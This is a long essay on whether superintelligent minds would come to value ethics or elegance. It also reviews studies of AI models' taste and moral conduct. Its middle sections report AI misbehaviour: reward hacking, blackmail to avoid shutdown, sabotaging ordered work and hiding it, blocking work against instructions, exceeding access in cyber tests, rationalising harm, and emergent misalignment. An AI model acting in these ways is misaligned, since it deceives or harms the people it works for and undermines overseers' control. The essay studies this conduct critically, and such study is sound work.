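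Bostrom discusses a method in which, roughly, a machine assigns a probability to each goal that might be the right one and picks the plan with the best average score. Suppose it assigns a 70% chance that only usable paperclips count and a 30% chance that any suitably bent wire does. One plan turns every office into wire and yields 1,000 clips that nobody can use. Another leaves the offices alone and yields 400 usable ones. The destructive plan averages 300 (0.3 × 1,000) and the other scores 400 under either goal, so the machine leaves the offices alone. It would destroy them if its estimate of the chance that any suitably bent wire counts rose above 40%.

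The method therefore depends on the rule that sets those percentages. Petersen admits that nobody knows how to write that rule and that the method would take an impossible amount of computing. He also doesn't fully answer the worry that the dilemma returns, because a rule that stays fixed while everything else changes looks very much like the machine's real final goal.

Coherence alone would not make a machine ethical. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering and whose aims all fit together. So Petersen adds a step about what a machine counts as itself. Software can copy, split and merge, so when a machine plans ahead, there will often be no clear answer about which later program is the same machine. It can still judge which programs carry on its goals. Bostrom calls a chain of such programs a "teleological thread".

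Petersen argues that the thread of goals connecting the machine to its successors also runs back to its designers, who gave it a goal much as it gives goals to its successors. It can guess why people want paperclips, and to fit its goal with theirs it will make clips that people can use. Even if its designer was a mad scientist taking revenge on her first boss, at an office supply store, the machine will see that her goals are connected to other people's in the same way, with no sharp line between them. It will end up looking for the most coherent combination of everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

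The backward step is the hardest to accept. The machine has a reason to pass its goal on to its successors, because otherwise they will make fewer paperclips. It has no similar reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. A woman might learn that her great-grandparents had eight children because they needed help on the farm, and understand them perfectly, without wanting to farm herself. Petersen could answer that her goals are already formed, while the machine is still working out its own and has to look somewhere for guidance. This is a good answer for a machine that is trying to find out what its makers meant, but one that only needs to decide whether staples count as paperclips could do so in any consistent way.

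Some goals may also be simple enough to need no learning. Petersen suspects that a superintelligence couldn't really have such a goal, but he isn't sure. He says that "we would still be in serious trouble" if somebody could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, and that goal were enough to get a superintelligence started. A small titanium cube could be specified almost that exactly.

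Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He finds each of his claims plausible but notes that the argument depends on all of them. For comparison, six independent claims, each 82% likely, would have about a 30% chance of all being true.

### A machine that judges its own goals

In *The Superwisdom Thesis*, Abecassis makes the stronger claim that a self-improving system "cannot maintain arbitrary, destructive goals." He describes a cycle in which the machine recognises something better than itself, wants to improve, and invents a way to do it. With each cycle, he argues, it sees more clearly what is valuable, until a goal like making paperclips seems incoherent to it.

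Yudkowsky and Soares describe how a machine might understand itself clearly and still keep such a goal. They imagine urging the cube machine to pursue happiness instead. The machine correctly predicts that after switching it would be happy and never want to change back. But it would also make fewer cubes, so it declines. It would refuse to rewrite itself to want beauty for the same reason.

They illustrate the refusal by reversing the offer. An alien offers a person a pill that would make her care more about tiny titanium cubes than about anything else. If she took it, she would beg not to be cured, because a cure would mean fewer cubes. But nobody would think her future gratitude was a reason to take the pill now. In the same way, the cube machine sees no reason to start caring about happiness, even if it would be glad of the change afterward.

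Abecassis might object that the machine refuses only because it judges the change by counting cubes, but it needs some standard to judge by. It can't reject cubes as inefficient, since efficiency depends on the task and a good cube factory makes cubes very efficiently. If it required every goal to serve some further goal, it would have to reject every final goal, including the love of elegance. Abecassis's own criterion, which favours whatever helps complex systems to arise and last, would rule out cubes but not coral reefs. But a machine would give up cubes on those grounds only if it already cared about complex systems, and the argument was supposed to explain how it came to care.

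The machine could discover that an accident of training had produced its goal and still keep the goal. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, by Dale and Saad, describes philosophers' arguments that natural selection shaped some human values in a way that debunks them, but such arguments work best against beliefs. If the machine believed that cubes were objectively good, and then learned that its training would have produced this belief whether or not it was true, it would have reason to doubt it. But if the machine simply wants cubes, it has no such belief to doubt, and it can go on wanting them, just as people still enjoy cake when they know that evolution gave them a taste for sugar.

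Reflection does sometimes change what people want. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* notes that people have overcome various instincts, including some forms of disgust, by thinking about them. Someone who feels queasy about organ transplants may decide to ignore the feeling. She does so because she also cares about people who need kidneys, so one of her values overrules another. A machine with many conflicting goals could revise itself in the same way, and training may well produce such machines. Abecassis's argument is stronger here than it is for the cube machine, which has only one goal. But a love of elegance would win only if the machine already had it and it was strong enough to overrule the machine's other goals.

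### Goals stated in concepts that change

The cube machine keeps the same goal however much it learns. Jessica Taylor doubts that advanced minds work like this. She denies that they divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay the same. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* uses her view as support.

Learning can change a mind's goals by changing the concepts it uses to define them. Suppose a machine wants to ring a million bells, scattered across the galaxy, at exactly the same moment. Then it discovers relativity and learns that two observers in relative motion can disagree about whether distant events happen at the same time, without either being wrong. Its original goal no longer determines what it should do, for example whether to pick one frame of reference or give each bell its own clock. Whatever it does, its goal has changed because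 it understood more physics.

Taylor also argues that greater intelligence makes preferences more consistent. A less intelligent machine might prefer a mine to a mill, a mill to a dam, and a dam to a mine. A trader could then charge it a small fee for each swap and repeat the cycle until it had nothing left. A smarter machine would notice the cycle and change at least one of its preferences.

Her most technical argument is that belief and value can trade places. Imagine two machines choosing between plans, each of which would make F cubes in a flood year and D cubes in a dry year. The first machine thinks the two kinds of year equally likely and cares equally about cubes made in either. The second thinks a flood twice as likely as a dry year but cares only half as much about cubes made in a flood. Their scores for a plan are

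first machine: F/2 + D/2 = (F + D)/2

second machine: (2/3)(F/2) + D/3 = (F + D)/3

The second score is always two-thirds of the first, so the machines rank every plan in the same order, and nobody could tell from their choices which one has the unusual belief and which has the unusual value. Taylor infers that if intelligence changes beliefs, it probably changes values too. She thinks this argument is weaker than the one about consistency. It also doesn't make people living near the mine any safer, because two machines that make identical choices are equally dangerous whether the difference lies in their beliefs or their values.

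Taylor doesn't conclude that all minds would end up with the same goals. A perfectly consistent mind could still want almost anything, and the machine that learned relativity would keep ringing bells. Her view makes a superintelligence's goals harder to predict, but it gives little reason to expect any particular goal.

Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, argues that a mind must hold its goals loosely to survive such changes of concept. Most people cope surprisingly well when a discovery upsets their picture of the world, and Gillis thinks this is because no single, fixed self has to adjust to it. A person drinking coffee in the morning has somewhat different concerns than when wandering about in the evening. People also simulate others' points of view and pick up bits of them. Some of these partial selves handle the new idea better than others, and when they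 merge again, the person's values have shifted a little.

Gillis infers that any machine able to do pioneering science must be open to the same drift. A machine too rigid to give up paperclips couldn't model people properly or exploit an unexpected discovery, so people would have a chance to notice and destroy it. But he doesn't find this very reassuring, because a dangerous machine would first drift to some other goal, "possibly weirdly alien", and then consume the universe in pursuit of it.

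Gillis generalises from one species. People may cope with changes in their concepts the way he describes, but other minds might do it differently. Some goals also survive scientific revolutions almost unchanged. Goldsmiths wanted gold long before anyone knew that its atoms have 79 protons, and the discovery gave them a better test for the same metal. Titanium is equally easy to define, so the cube machine could probably learn a great deal of physics and still recognise a titanium cube. A goal such as "make people happy" seems much more likely to shift.

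### Competition between minds

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* follows the philosopher Nick Land in predicting that the winners of a long competition between minds will want intelligence for its own sake. An AI that wants to make paperclips and has learned fundamental physics has to keep translating between particles and the bent wire it wants to make. It also has to resist changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. A rival that wants to become more intelligent doesn't have to do either.

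Even a small disadvantage could matter over time. Suppose the paperclip maker and its rival start with equal resources and would both double them every year, except that the paperclip maker ends each year with 1% less because it protects its goal. After a hundred years the rival would have about 2.7 times as much (1 divided by 0.99<sup>100</sup>).

The argument is weakest in assuming that a mind with another goal, such as making paperclips, would be at a disadvantage. The essay concedes that a paperclip maker could pursue science and hoard computing power "for now", without valuing either for its own sake. If it put off making paperclips until it had won, its only extra burden would be remembering what a paperclip is. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake would have a disadvantage too, because it might spend years on brilliant theories that never helped it compete.

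The smartest mind may not win, since thinking takes time and energy. A commenter noted that ants are very successful and suggested that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might outcompete a few very clever ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing to rule the universe, and that if they were, people could change the ants' surroundings faster than the ants could adapt. This is a reasonable answer about ants, but people have had less success against bacteria, which evolve resistance to one antibiotic after another.

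The author thinks the crux is the possibility that a machine with a petty goal wins early and then prevents any rival from arising. The reply is that it would still need intelligence to repair itself, police its descendants and watch for threats it couldn't foresee. But needing intelligence is different from loving it. A machine that had to be clever to protect its paperclips could go on wanting paperclips, and with no rivals left, this wouldn't put it at a disadvantage.

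Human history partly supports the essay's argument. An instinct to explore the next valley has grown into a wish to map the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, and a desire for status has led to category theory, a highly abstract branch of mathematics. As the author admits, though, the people who do these things still want sex and food. Intelligence seems to have added new goals without removing the old ones. The author would reconsider if more capable models kept pursuing their literal training targets as their concepts changed, so experiments may eventually help settle the question.

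Others have made different proposals about what minds come to value. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* claims that complex systems tend towards cooperation. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, the researcher davidad recalls that he once didn't worry about AI because he thought minds were naturally drawn to value something like "sophistication". He later retracted those comments and is now tempted to take back the retraction. Of all these proposals, sophistication is the closest to what Abecassis has in mind.

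### The true, the beautiful and the good

Zsolt Tanko comes closer still in *ASI motives and the ontonormative goods (re IABIED's core argument)* (2026), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Tanko argues that any superintelligence would have to value all three "ontonormative goods", which are truth, beauty and goodness. The book compares the coming of a hostile superintelligence to the melting of an ice cube in hot water, which is certain even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule. Tanko thinks it is equally certain that a superintelligence will share these basic human values, however unpredictable its particular actions are.

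The case for truth is that a mind with false beliefs would keep failing at whatever it tried. Tanko argues that beauty leads to ideas that are simple, easy to use and widely applicable. A superintelligence would need such ideas, so it would use beauty as a guide and come to see its virtue "in itself". As for goodness, any agent that has to keep itself going must care about what happens to it. Some things are good for it and others bad, and from this it would form a general concept of the good that shaped everything it did.

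Each step establishes less than Tanko needs. The cube machine would want true beliefs about ore, but not ones that would never affect its cubes. If it used beauty to find good theories, it would have reason to follow beauty only while that worked. Warm blood is good for a tick, but the tick's interest in blood does not lead it to care about the dog it feeds on. Tanko denies that the argument yields only instrumental goodness, and says that the same process gave people their sense of the good. But people also evolved in families and groups whose members needed one another, and a machine need not develop that way.

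A commenter asked how these values differed from goals that almost any agent would find useful, and whether a machine might find more beauty in spirals than in humans. Tanko agreed that one could restate the argument in terms of useful goals, and said that it makes no claim about what would happen to people. To support the general trend, Tanko pointed out that people have become more concerned about animals and the environment as they have met their basic needs, and that a superintelligence would be more secure than people have ever been. But those people already had some sympathy, and wealth made it easier to act on, whereas wealth would not give sympathy to a machine that began with none.

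### If one of these arguments succeeded

Each argument predicts a different change in what a superintelligence wants, so the consequences for humans differ as well.

| Argument | What a superintelligence would come to want | What might protect humans |
|---|---|---|
| Realism with internalism | Whatever is truly good | Being part of what is good |
| Petersen | A coherent combination of everyone's goals | Their wish to go on living |
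| Abecassis on self-assessment | Goals that meet its own standard | A standard that favours humans |
| Taylor and Gillis | Something other than its original goal | Chance |
| Selection pressure | More intelligence | Being useful for that |
| Tanko | Truth, beauty and goodness | Perhaps their beauty |

Petersen's argument would benefit people the most, but it doesn't depend on their elegance. His machine would take the wishes of a badly designed species as seriously as those of an elegant one. The selection argument would benefit people the least, and its author accepts that a real superintelligence might not care at all whether humans survive.

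Moral realism could turn out well or badly for humans. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* holds that well-being is what matters. It considers the possibility that a superintelligence might conclude it could produce more well-being by using human bodies as raw material. The paper treats this as unlikely, but accepts that "if it's objectively good to kill us, then we should be killed." On this view, a superintelligence could be moved by everything that is truly valuable, and recognise that humans are elegant, without their elegance giving it any reason to spare them.

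For Abecassis's argument to work, understanding must lead a mind to value elegance, and specifically the sort that humans have. Showing that intelligent minds outgrow petty goals would not be enough, because the cube machine might lose interest in cubes, devote itself to beautiful theorems, and still want the valley for computers.

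## Evidence from AI systems and people on judging well and acting well

Nobody can test a superintelligence yet, but researchers have tested language models and people in ways that bear on two of the premises. Evidence that more capable minds are better at telling what is elegant would support premise 1, and evidence that minds act on their judgments of good and bad would support premise 4. A mind can judge well without acting accordingly, as the wine buyer does, so a model's good taste is not evidence about its conduct.

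### Elegance in mathematics

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, asked 63 people with some college mathematics to rate how interesting competition problems were, from 0 to 100. They asked 12 language models to rate the same problems. The squared correlation between a model's average ratings and the human averages ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. The squared correlation between two random halves of the human group was 0.72, so the best models matched the human average about as well as other people did.

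The models best at mathematics did not have the most human-like taste. Mistral 7B, one of the smallest models in the study, came closest to the spread of human ratings, while GPT-5 and o3 were among the furthest from it. The test is a little unfair, because the researchers gave each model the same problem 20 times, and one person asked 20 times wouldn't disagree with themselves the way a crowd disagrees either.

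A more telling difference is that people's ratings of interest and difficulty were only moderately related, with an average squared correlation of 0.47, while the figure was 0.9 or more for the models that reason at length before answering. Those models seem to have treated hard problems as interesting ones. That would be a poor way to find elegance, since some of the most elegant problems have very easy solutions.

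Mishra and colleagues also asked 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how important it is to them that a problem is stated simply and elegantly. Their answers covered the whole range from "not important" to "very important", while most models kept giving the same one or two answers.

Writing elegant proofs is a different skill from recognising them. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) compares correct proofs that language models wrote for 382 competition problems. One of its measures resembles description length. A second model shortens each proof as far as it can without changing the argument, and the score is the original word count divided by the new one. A 700-word proof that shrinks to 200 words scores 3.5, roughly the average for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

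The most accurate models scored highest on four of the five measures of quality, but across all the models, most of the measures were only weakly related to accuracy. Models wrote more concise proofs when asked to, though they often made somewhat more mistakes. A proof may therefore be long-winded only because nobody rewarded the model for brevity. When models couldn't solve a problem, they often wrote proofs that looked elegant but were wrong, so elegance was not a reliable sign that a proof was correct.

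Appearances can also mislead a model that grades proofs. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that two models, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, gave slightly higher marks to proofs with dense notation. The correlations were 0.17 and 0.16, so notation accounted for less than 3% of the variation in marks. A third model, GPT-5.2 Pro, showed no such bias. This is weak evidence that better graders are less swayed by appearances, but the models were judging correctness, not elegance.

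### Pictures

Model size has helped more with judging pictures. *GenArena* (2026) tested three sizes of one vision model on predicting which of two images people had preferred. Accuracy rose with size, reaching 68.0% for the largest, compared with about 50% for guessing. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026) found that several models ranked images much as people did, with correlations from 0.54 to 0.86. These correlations were probably calculated from only about seven images, since with that many, a correlation of 0.86 would have the reported 1.4% probability of arising by chance.

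In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), AI models' average beauty ratings were about 1.3 to 1.4 points higher than people's, but a constant difference like this doesn't change which things a model prefers. *Understanding Machine Taste* (2026) reviews other recent work and concludes that models pick up real aesthetic qualities, but that their judgements can still differ substantially from those of experts or people in general.

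### Promising research ideas

Scientists often choose between ideas by taste, and experiments can show whether they chose well. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two AI research ideas would perform better on standard tests. Without further training, the models did no better than chance. After training on 6,000 past results, GPT-4.1 picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 new pairs.

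The researchers then recruited 25 experts and had five of them vote on each of 45 harder pairs. The experts judged 22 pairs correctly, and the trained system judged 29 correctly. The system was also less likely than the experts to choose the more mathematically complex idea when it was the worse one. This resembles a sound preference for simplicity, although the system learned it from results and did not need to find simple ideas attractive.

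Training on results seems to matter more here than size. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained this way could beat leading models that were not. But capability still helped models learn. When Wen and colleagues gave the older GPT-3.5 the same training as GPT-4.1, its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%.

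Models do worse when they have to come up with the ideas. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six language models a library of papers published up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them. They compared the proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026, using how closely those papers resembled one another as the human standard. The proposals reached about 26% of that standard in their choice of earlier work to cite and 18% in their ideas. Later models did no better than earlier ones.

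Agreement with published work is an imperfect measure of taste, because an original proposal might not resemble anything published. Zhong and colleagues therefore had experts compare the models' proposals with real papers without knowing which were which. The proposals did worst on expected success, and those that resembled no human paper did worst of all. But at least four of the six models were smaller versions within their model families, and larger versions might have better taste.

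### Right and wrong

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, found that language models' moral choices get closer to people's fairly steadily as the models get larger. He asked 75 versions of language models whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and compared the weight they gave to nine factors, such as age and number of lives, with the weights implied by 40 million human decisions. A model ten times larger was typically about 21% closer to the human weights. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in size would halve the distance.

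A model's judgments can move closer to those of the human participants without getting better. The participants tended to spare executives over homeless people, for example, and a model that came to share this bias would agree with them more.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found the opposite trend. Kirgis gave 21 models 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. Within each company's range, the ratings of larger and more capable models tended to differ more from the Americans' ratings, because these models gave more weight to care and fairness and less to loyalty and authority. Kirgis calls the results preliminary. Someone who thinks care and fairness matter most might say these models were wiser than the public, but the study can't show this without assuming an answer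 to the moral question.

A third study found that model size had little effect. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) put six moral dilemmas to 13 models and sorted the answers using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% for human adults. Even the smallest model's answers fell mostly into these two stages.

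Kasat and colleagues suspect that developers trained the models to sound principled. This may be right, but a model could also have learned good reasons from the moral philosophy in its training data. A student who learns calculus from a textbook doesn't understand it any less because they skipped the centuries of confusion that came before it.

### Learning taste from people

None of these studies shows that taste follows from intelligence, because language models learn by predicting what people have written, and developers then train them further on human ratings. A larger model predicts human writing better, so it will tend to move closer to human taste, whatever that taste is. If the birds who want a prime number of stones in every nest had written the training text, larger models would agree more reliably that thirteen stones are correct. Takemoto similarly suggests that his own result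 may reflect larger models converging on the mixture of views in their training data.

Further training can also narrow a model's taste. *Position* (2025) tested reward models, which developers train on human preferences to score images automatically. When a prompt called for an image that departs from conventional beauty, most of these models were worse at picking the right one than the models they were built from, and some did worse than guessing.

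The studies of research ideas avoid part of this problem because they use experimental results, rather than anyone's taste, to determine which idea was better. An even better test would use a system that had never seen human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and games against itself, and rediscovered many of the openings that people favour. Very different minds can apparently find the same patterns when they share a task, which supports premise 1. But AlphaZero, like Stockfish, didn't need to value good positions except as a means to winning.

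### Models that know better

A model may not act on its own judgement, whatever the source of that judgement. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes programming tests in which AI models interfered with the scoring instead of solving the problem. OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run on one task from another set. After o3 had produced one such plan, METR asked it whether the plan was what the user intended, and it answered no in all ten attempts.

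On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, and it still cheated in most runs. When the researchers presented the task as help for scientists whose work had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. The humans who took the same tests could earn money by scoring well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way.

Some of this has innocent explanations. On certain tasks, o3 consistently answered that its shortcut was what the user wanted, and it may have treated others as games in which finding a loophole is part of the challenge. It also gave disapproving answers only when asked, so it may not have made that judgement when it chose the plan. Similarly, a person who eats someone else's lunch may not think about whose it was until a colleague asks.

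Newer models behave in similar ways. METR's 2026 report, which the podcaster Robert Wiblin quotes, found that AI agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's published safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, lists two cases in which the model used unfair methods after considering whether they were ethical. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 fixed prices in a business simulation after describing price-fixing as unethical, and then rationalised it.

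Researchers have also looked for harmful conduct in fictional workplaces. In a 2025 study, some models threatened to blackmail a user to avoid being shut down, and several had noted in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) followed this up with new cases in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* and asked whether a model had failed to see a harm or had seen it and gone ahead, which is often hard to tell. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a suspicious payment from investors without describing this as fraud. In a similar run, it recognised the problem and refused.

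The same experiments contain some of the best evidence *for* premise 4. In one scenario, a research team ordered a model to help with an experiment that the model had objected to on ethical grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Most of the other models never hid anything, but several blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs. These models seem to have acted on a moral judgement even though the team had told them to proceed.

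Lynch and colleagues searched for striking failures, so their figures don't show how often models behave like this in ordinary use. Twelve of Gemini's 20 runs also included a comment that the situation might be a test. Even so, the results count against the idea that a model's moral language never affects what it does. They also show that a model that acts on its own moral judgement isn't necessarily safe for the people around it.

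### Making excuses

In 2026 Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake had left a connection open. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite considerable evidence to the contrary. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

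Other models were more responsive. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised the systems were real, though it usually continued when Anthropic replayed the situation.

The excuses may be evidence that moral judgements have some influence on these models. A man who doesn't care at all about cheating on his taxes has no need to persuade himself that everyone does it, and perhaps a model that didn't care at all about the harm would have no need to explain it away. But human writing is full of excuses, and a model could have learned to produce them without feeling any conflict. Anthropic looked for the cause in its training and couldn't find a single one.

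Motivational internalists can accept all these cases by doubting that the models' disapproval is sincere or by supposing that a stronger drive to finish the task overrode it. Either explanation weakens the practical hope behind premise 4, because we can expect a superintelligence to protect humans only if its good judgements prevail over its other aims.

Kasat and colleagues found a smaller version of the same gap, between the reasons models gave and the actions they said they would take. Most models chose actions that fitted their stated reasons, but some gave high-minded reasons for choices more typical of a lower stage. The gap was smallest in the largest reasoning models. This mildly favours Abecassis, though a model gives up much less by choosing an answer to a dilemma than by forgoing a high score.

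### Consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure what models prefer rather than what they call good. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and looked for a single scale of value that would predict the choices. Larger models were more consistent, as Jessica Taylor would predict. Their choices fitted such a scale better, and they had fewer circular preferences.

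The preferences were consistent, but that did not make them admirable. The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Preferences also became more alike as models got larger. Abecassis would expect this if the models were all discovering real value, but they had learned from much of the same text, so their preferences would probably have become more alike anyway.

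The choices may also not reveal values at all. The researchers made the models pick one outcome from each pair, so a model that regarded two lives as equal could show this only by answering inconsistently. A real concern for human life should not change with the format of a question, but Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that models' stated preferences often did.

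### When narrow training spreads

The cube machine example depends on a designer being able to replace a mind's goal without changing anything else. An experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 suggests that this isn't true of language models. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model also gave hostile answers on subjects unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were of this kind. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

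The effect seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code to use in a security class, the same code didn't make the model hostile. Without that request, the model apparently learned something like "I am the sort of assistant who harms people" and applied it widely. If values are tied to concepts in this way, a designer may be unable to give a model an arbitrary goal without changing its understanding of the world.

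This is real evidence that a model's goals are not separate parts, but it doesn't show that they tend towards kindness. A modest amount of training turned a capable model against people, and its general intelligence did not prevent this. Its values may also be linked because it learned from human writing, where characters who secretly sabotage their clients are usually bad in other ways too.

A variation on this experiment could test Abecassis's claim that a mind that detects efficiency in a honeycomb will also detect it in moral decisions. Researchers could train a model to prefer elegant proofs and see whether it then treated people better. If it did, and a model trained to prefer clumsy proofs did not, his argument would have much better support.

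### Clever people and ethics professors

More intelligent people seem to commit fewer violent crimes. In a 2012 study of about 700,000 Swedish men who took an intelligence test at conscription, Thomas Frisell and colleagues found that those with higher scores were less likely to have been convicted of a violent crime. But the link was only about half as strong when full brothers were compared with each other, which suggests that family background explains much of it. Clever people may also have easier ways than violence to get what they want, and may be better at avoiding arrest.

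In laboratory games, the advantage of intelligence looks largely instrumental. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos found in 2019 that groups of more intelligent people cooperated more when they played the same game repeatedly. The effect was strong when cheating brought an immediate gain but a larger loss later. The cube machine would also cooperate then, and would stop when cheating produced more cubes.

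Moral expertise may be a better comparison than intelligence, since premise 4 is about what a mind does with its judgement of value. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethics professors with other philosophers and with professors in other fields. The ethicists were no more likely than either group to vote or answer students' emails. In a survey published in 2014, 60% of the ethicists rated regularly eating mammal meat as bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not much less than the 45% of professors outside philosophy. Schwitzgebel had earlier found that academic libraries were missing more ethics books than comparable philosophy books, though this doesn't show who took them.

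Moral judgements may still affect behaviour despite these results. The ethicists may have started out worse than other people and improved, or may have acted well in ways that nobody measured. In a later experiment, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned some students to read about and discuss the ethics of eating meat. The share of those students' larger campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while it stayed at 52% for students who had discussed charity.

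So an argument can change what some people do. Hume could reply that these students already disliked cruelty to animals and had only learned that their meals involved it. The study can't rule this out, because that would require students who had no sympathy for animals to begin with, and they would be hard to find.

### From known minds to possible ones

A critic of Abecassis might cite o3 as a mind that judges correctly and acts badly. The model does show that such minds can exist at roughly the present level of ability. Abecassis could answer that o3 isn't nearly intelligent enough, and that real wisdom appears only after a machine can improve itself. He would then need some evidence that models act on their judgement more as they become more capable.

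The signs so far are mixed. METR's impression was that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models. But in simulations based on the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took seriously harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes to its training may explain the improvement. If so, the improvement gives some reason for hope, though a different one from Abecassis's, because it came from people working to make the models behave better.

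Language models and people are also too closely related to count as independent examples. Humans evolved depending on one another, and language models learn from what humans wrote. If both respond to suffering or enjoy a short proof, the reason may be this shared background rather than intelligence itself. A system that became highly capable without human text, ratings or company would be better evidence of what intelligence brings with it, but testing one could be dangerous.

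## What a mind that sought beauty or simplicity would do with humans

Premise 5 is that a mind that responds to the elegance of humans keeps them alive and well. This could be false even if the other four premises are true. A gardener who loves roses may dig up a healthy bush to make room for a finer one. He sees what is good about the old bush, and it moves him, but he wants the best garden he can have. The mind might treat people the same way.

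A mind that valued beauty or simplicity might cherish the particular humans it found, as some gardeners would never dig up a rose that their grandmother planted. But if it tried to get as much beauty or simplicity as it could, it would keep people alive, healthy and free only if it had no better use for the matter and energy they need.

Jürgen Schmidhuber and Elon Musk have each argued that a mind with the right interests would want humans around. Schmidhuber's argument is easier to check because it includes an exact theory of beauty.

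### Beauty as compression

Schmidhuber is a computer scientist whose work on neural networks helped lead to today's AI. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), he ties beauty to description length, which he treats as dependent on the observer. An observer stores what it has seen as briefly as its current knowledge allows. Among comparable things, the most beautiful to that observer is the one it can describe in the fewest bits.

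*Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), a longer account of Schmidhuber's theory, applies this to faces. Someone who has seen many faces can remember a typical one and store each new face as a list of differences from it. A face close to the typical one needs only a short list, so it looks more beautiful. He thinks this explains why many people prefer faces that resemble their own, which they see every day in the mirror.

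A machine that sought only this kind of beauty would have no use for humans. It could sit in a dark room, where everything it saw would be perfectly easy to describe. Schmidhuber uses the dark room to show why he wouldn't reward a machine for beauty alone. He wouldn't reward it for novelty alone either, because it could then stare at a screen of white noise, which is always new but from which it would learn nothing.

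He proposes to reward the machine for learning. If B(D, O(t)) is the beauty of some data D to an observer O at time t, then the interest of the data is the change in its beauty:

I(D, O(t)) = B(D, O(t)) − B(D, O(t−1))

Schmidhuber defines the beauty of data as minus the number of bits the observer needs to encode it, and its interest as the increase in that beauty. Suppose that a record of a planet's positions took 1,000 bits yesterday. Today the observer notices that the planet moves in an ellipse, and the record takes only 400 bits. Its interest is −400 − (−1,000), or 600 bits, and the machine receives that much reward. If the observer learns nothing more by tomorrow, the record will still take 400 bits, so it will be as beautiful as before but its interest will be zero.

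The theory fits some familiar experiences. People don't usually want to hear a song they have just heard ten times in a row, or one so strange that they can't find any pattern in it. They prefer something in between, and eventually tire of that too. Schmidhuber thinks scientists and artists also follow this principle. Newton's law of gravity, for example, made it possible to describe the fall of every apple more briefly.

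A superintelligence built on this principle would probably find humans fascinating at first, since so much about their bodies, languages and societies remains unexplained. But each discovery would leave less to interest it. It would learn to predict part of what people do, and the rest might depend on accidents it could never predict, which would be as dull as white noise. Once it had learned everything it could, it would find humanity beautiful but boring. It might lose interest even sooner, because Schmidhuber's machine also turns away from a subject when learning about something else would take less effort.

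### Devices that reveal a seed

Schmidhuber was more hopeful. According to *Taking the AI's Perspective*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he argued that AI would by default be fascinated by humans and protect them. He reasoned that science and art both find simplicity in complicated data, and humans produce both, so a machine that wanted simple explanations would see humans as natural allies.

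Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him in the question session after a talk at MIRI's 2009 Singularity Summit. He granted that humans would be a better source of simple explanations than static on a screen, but described an even better one. A pseudorandom generator turns a short number, called a seed, into a long string that looks random. The machine could fill its surroundings with devices that each print such a string and then reveal the seed.

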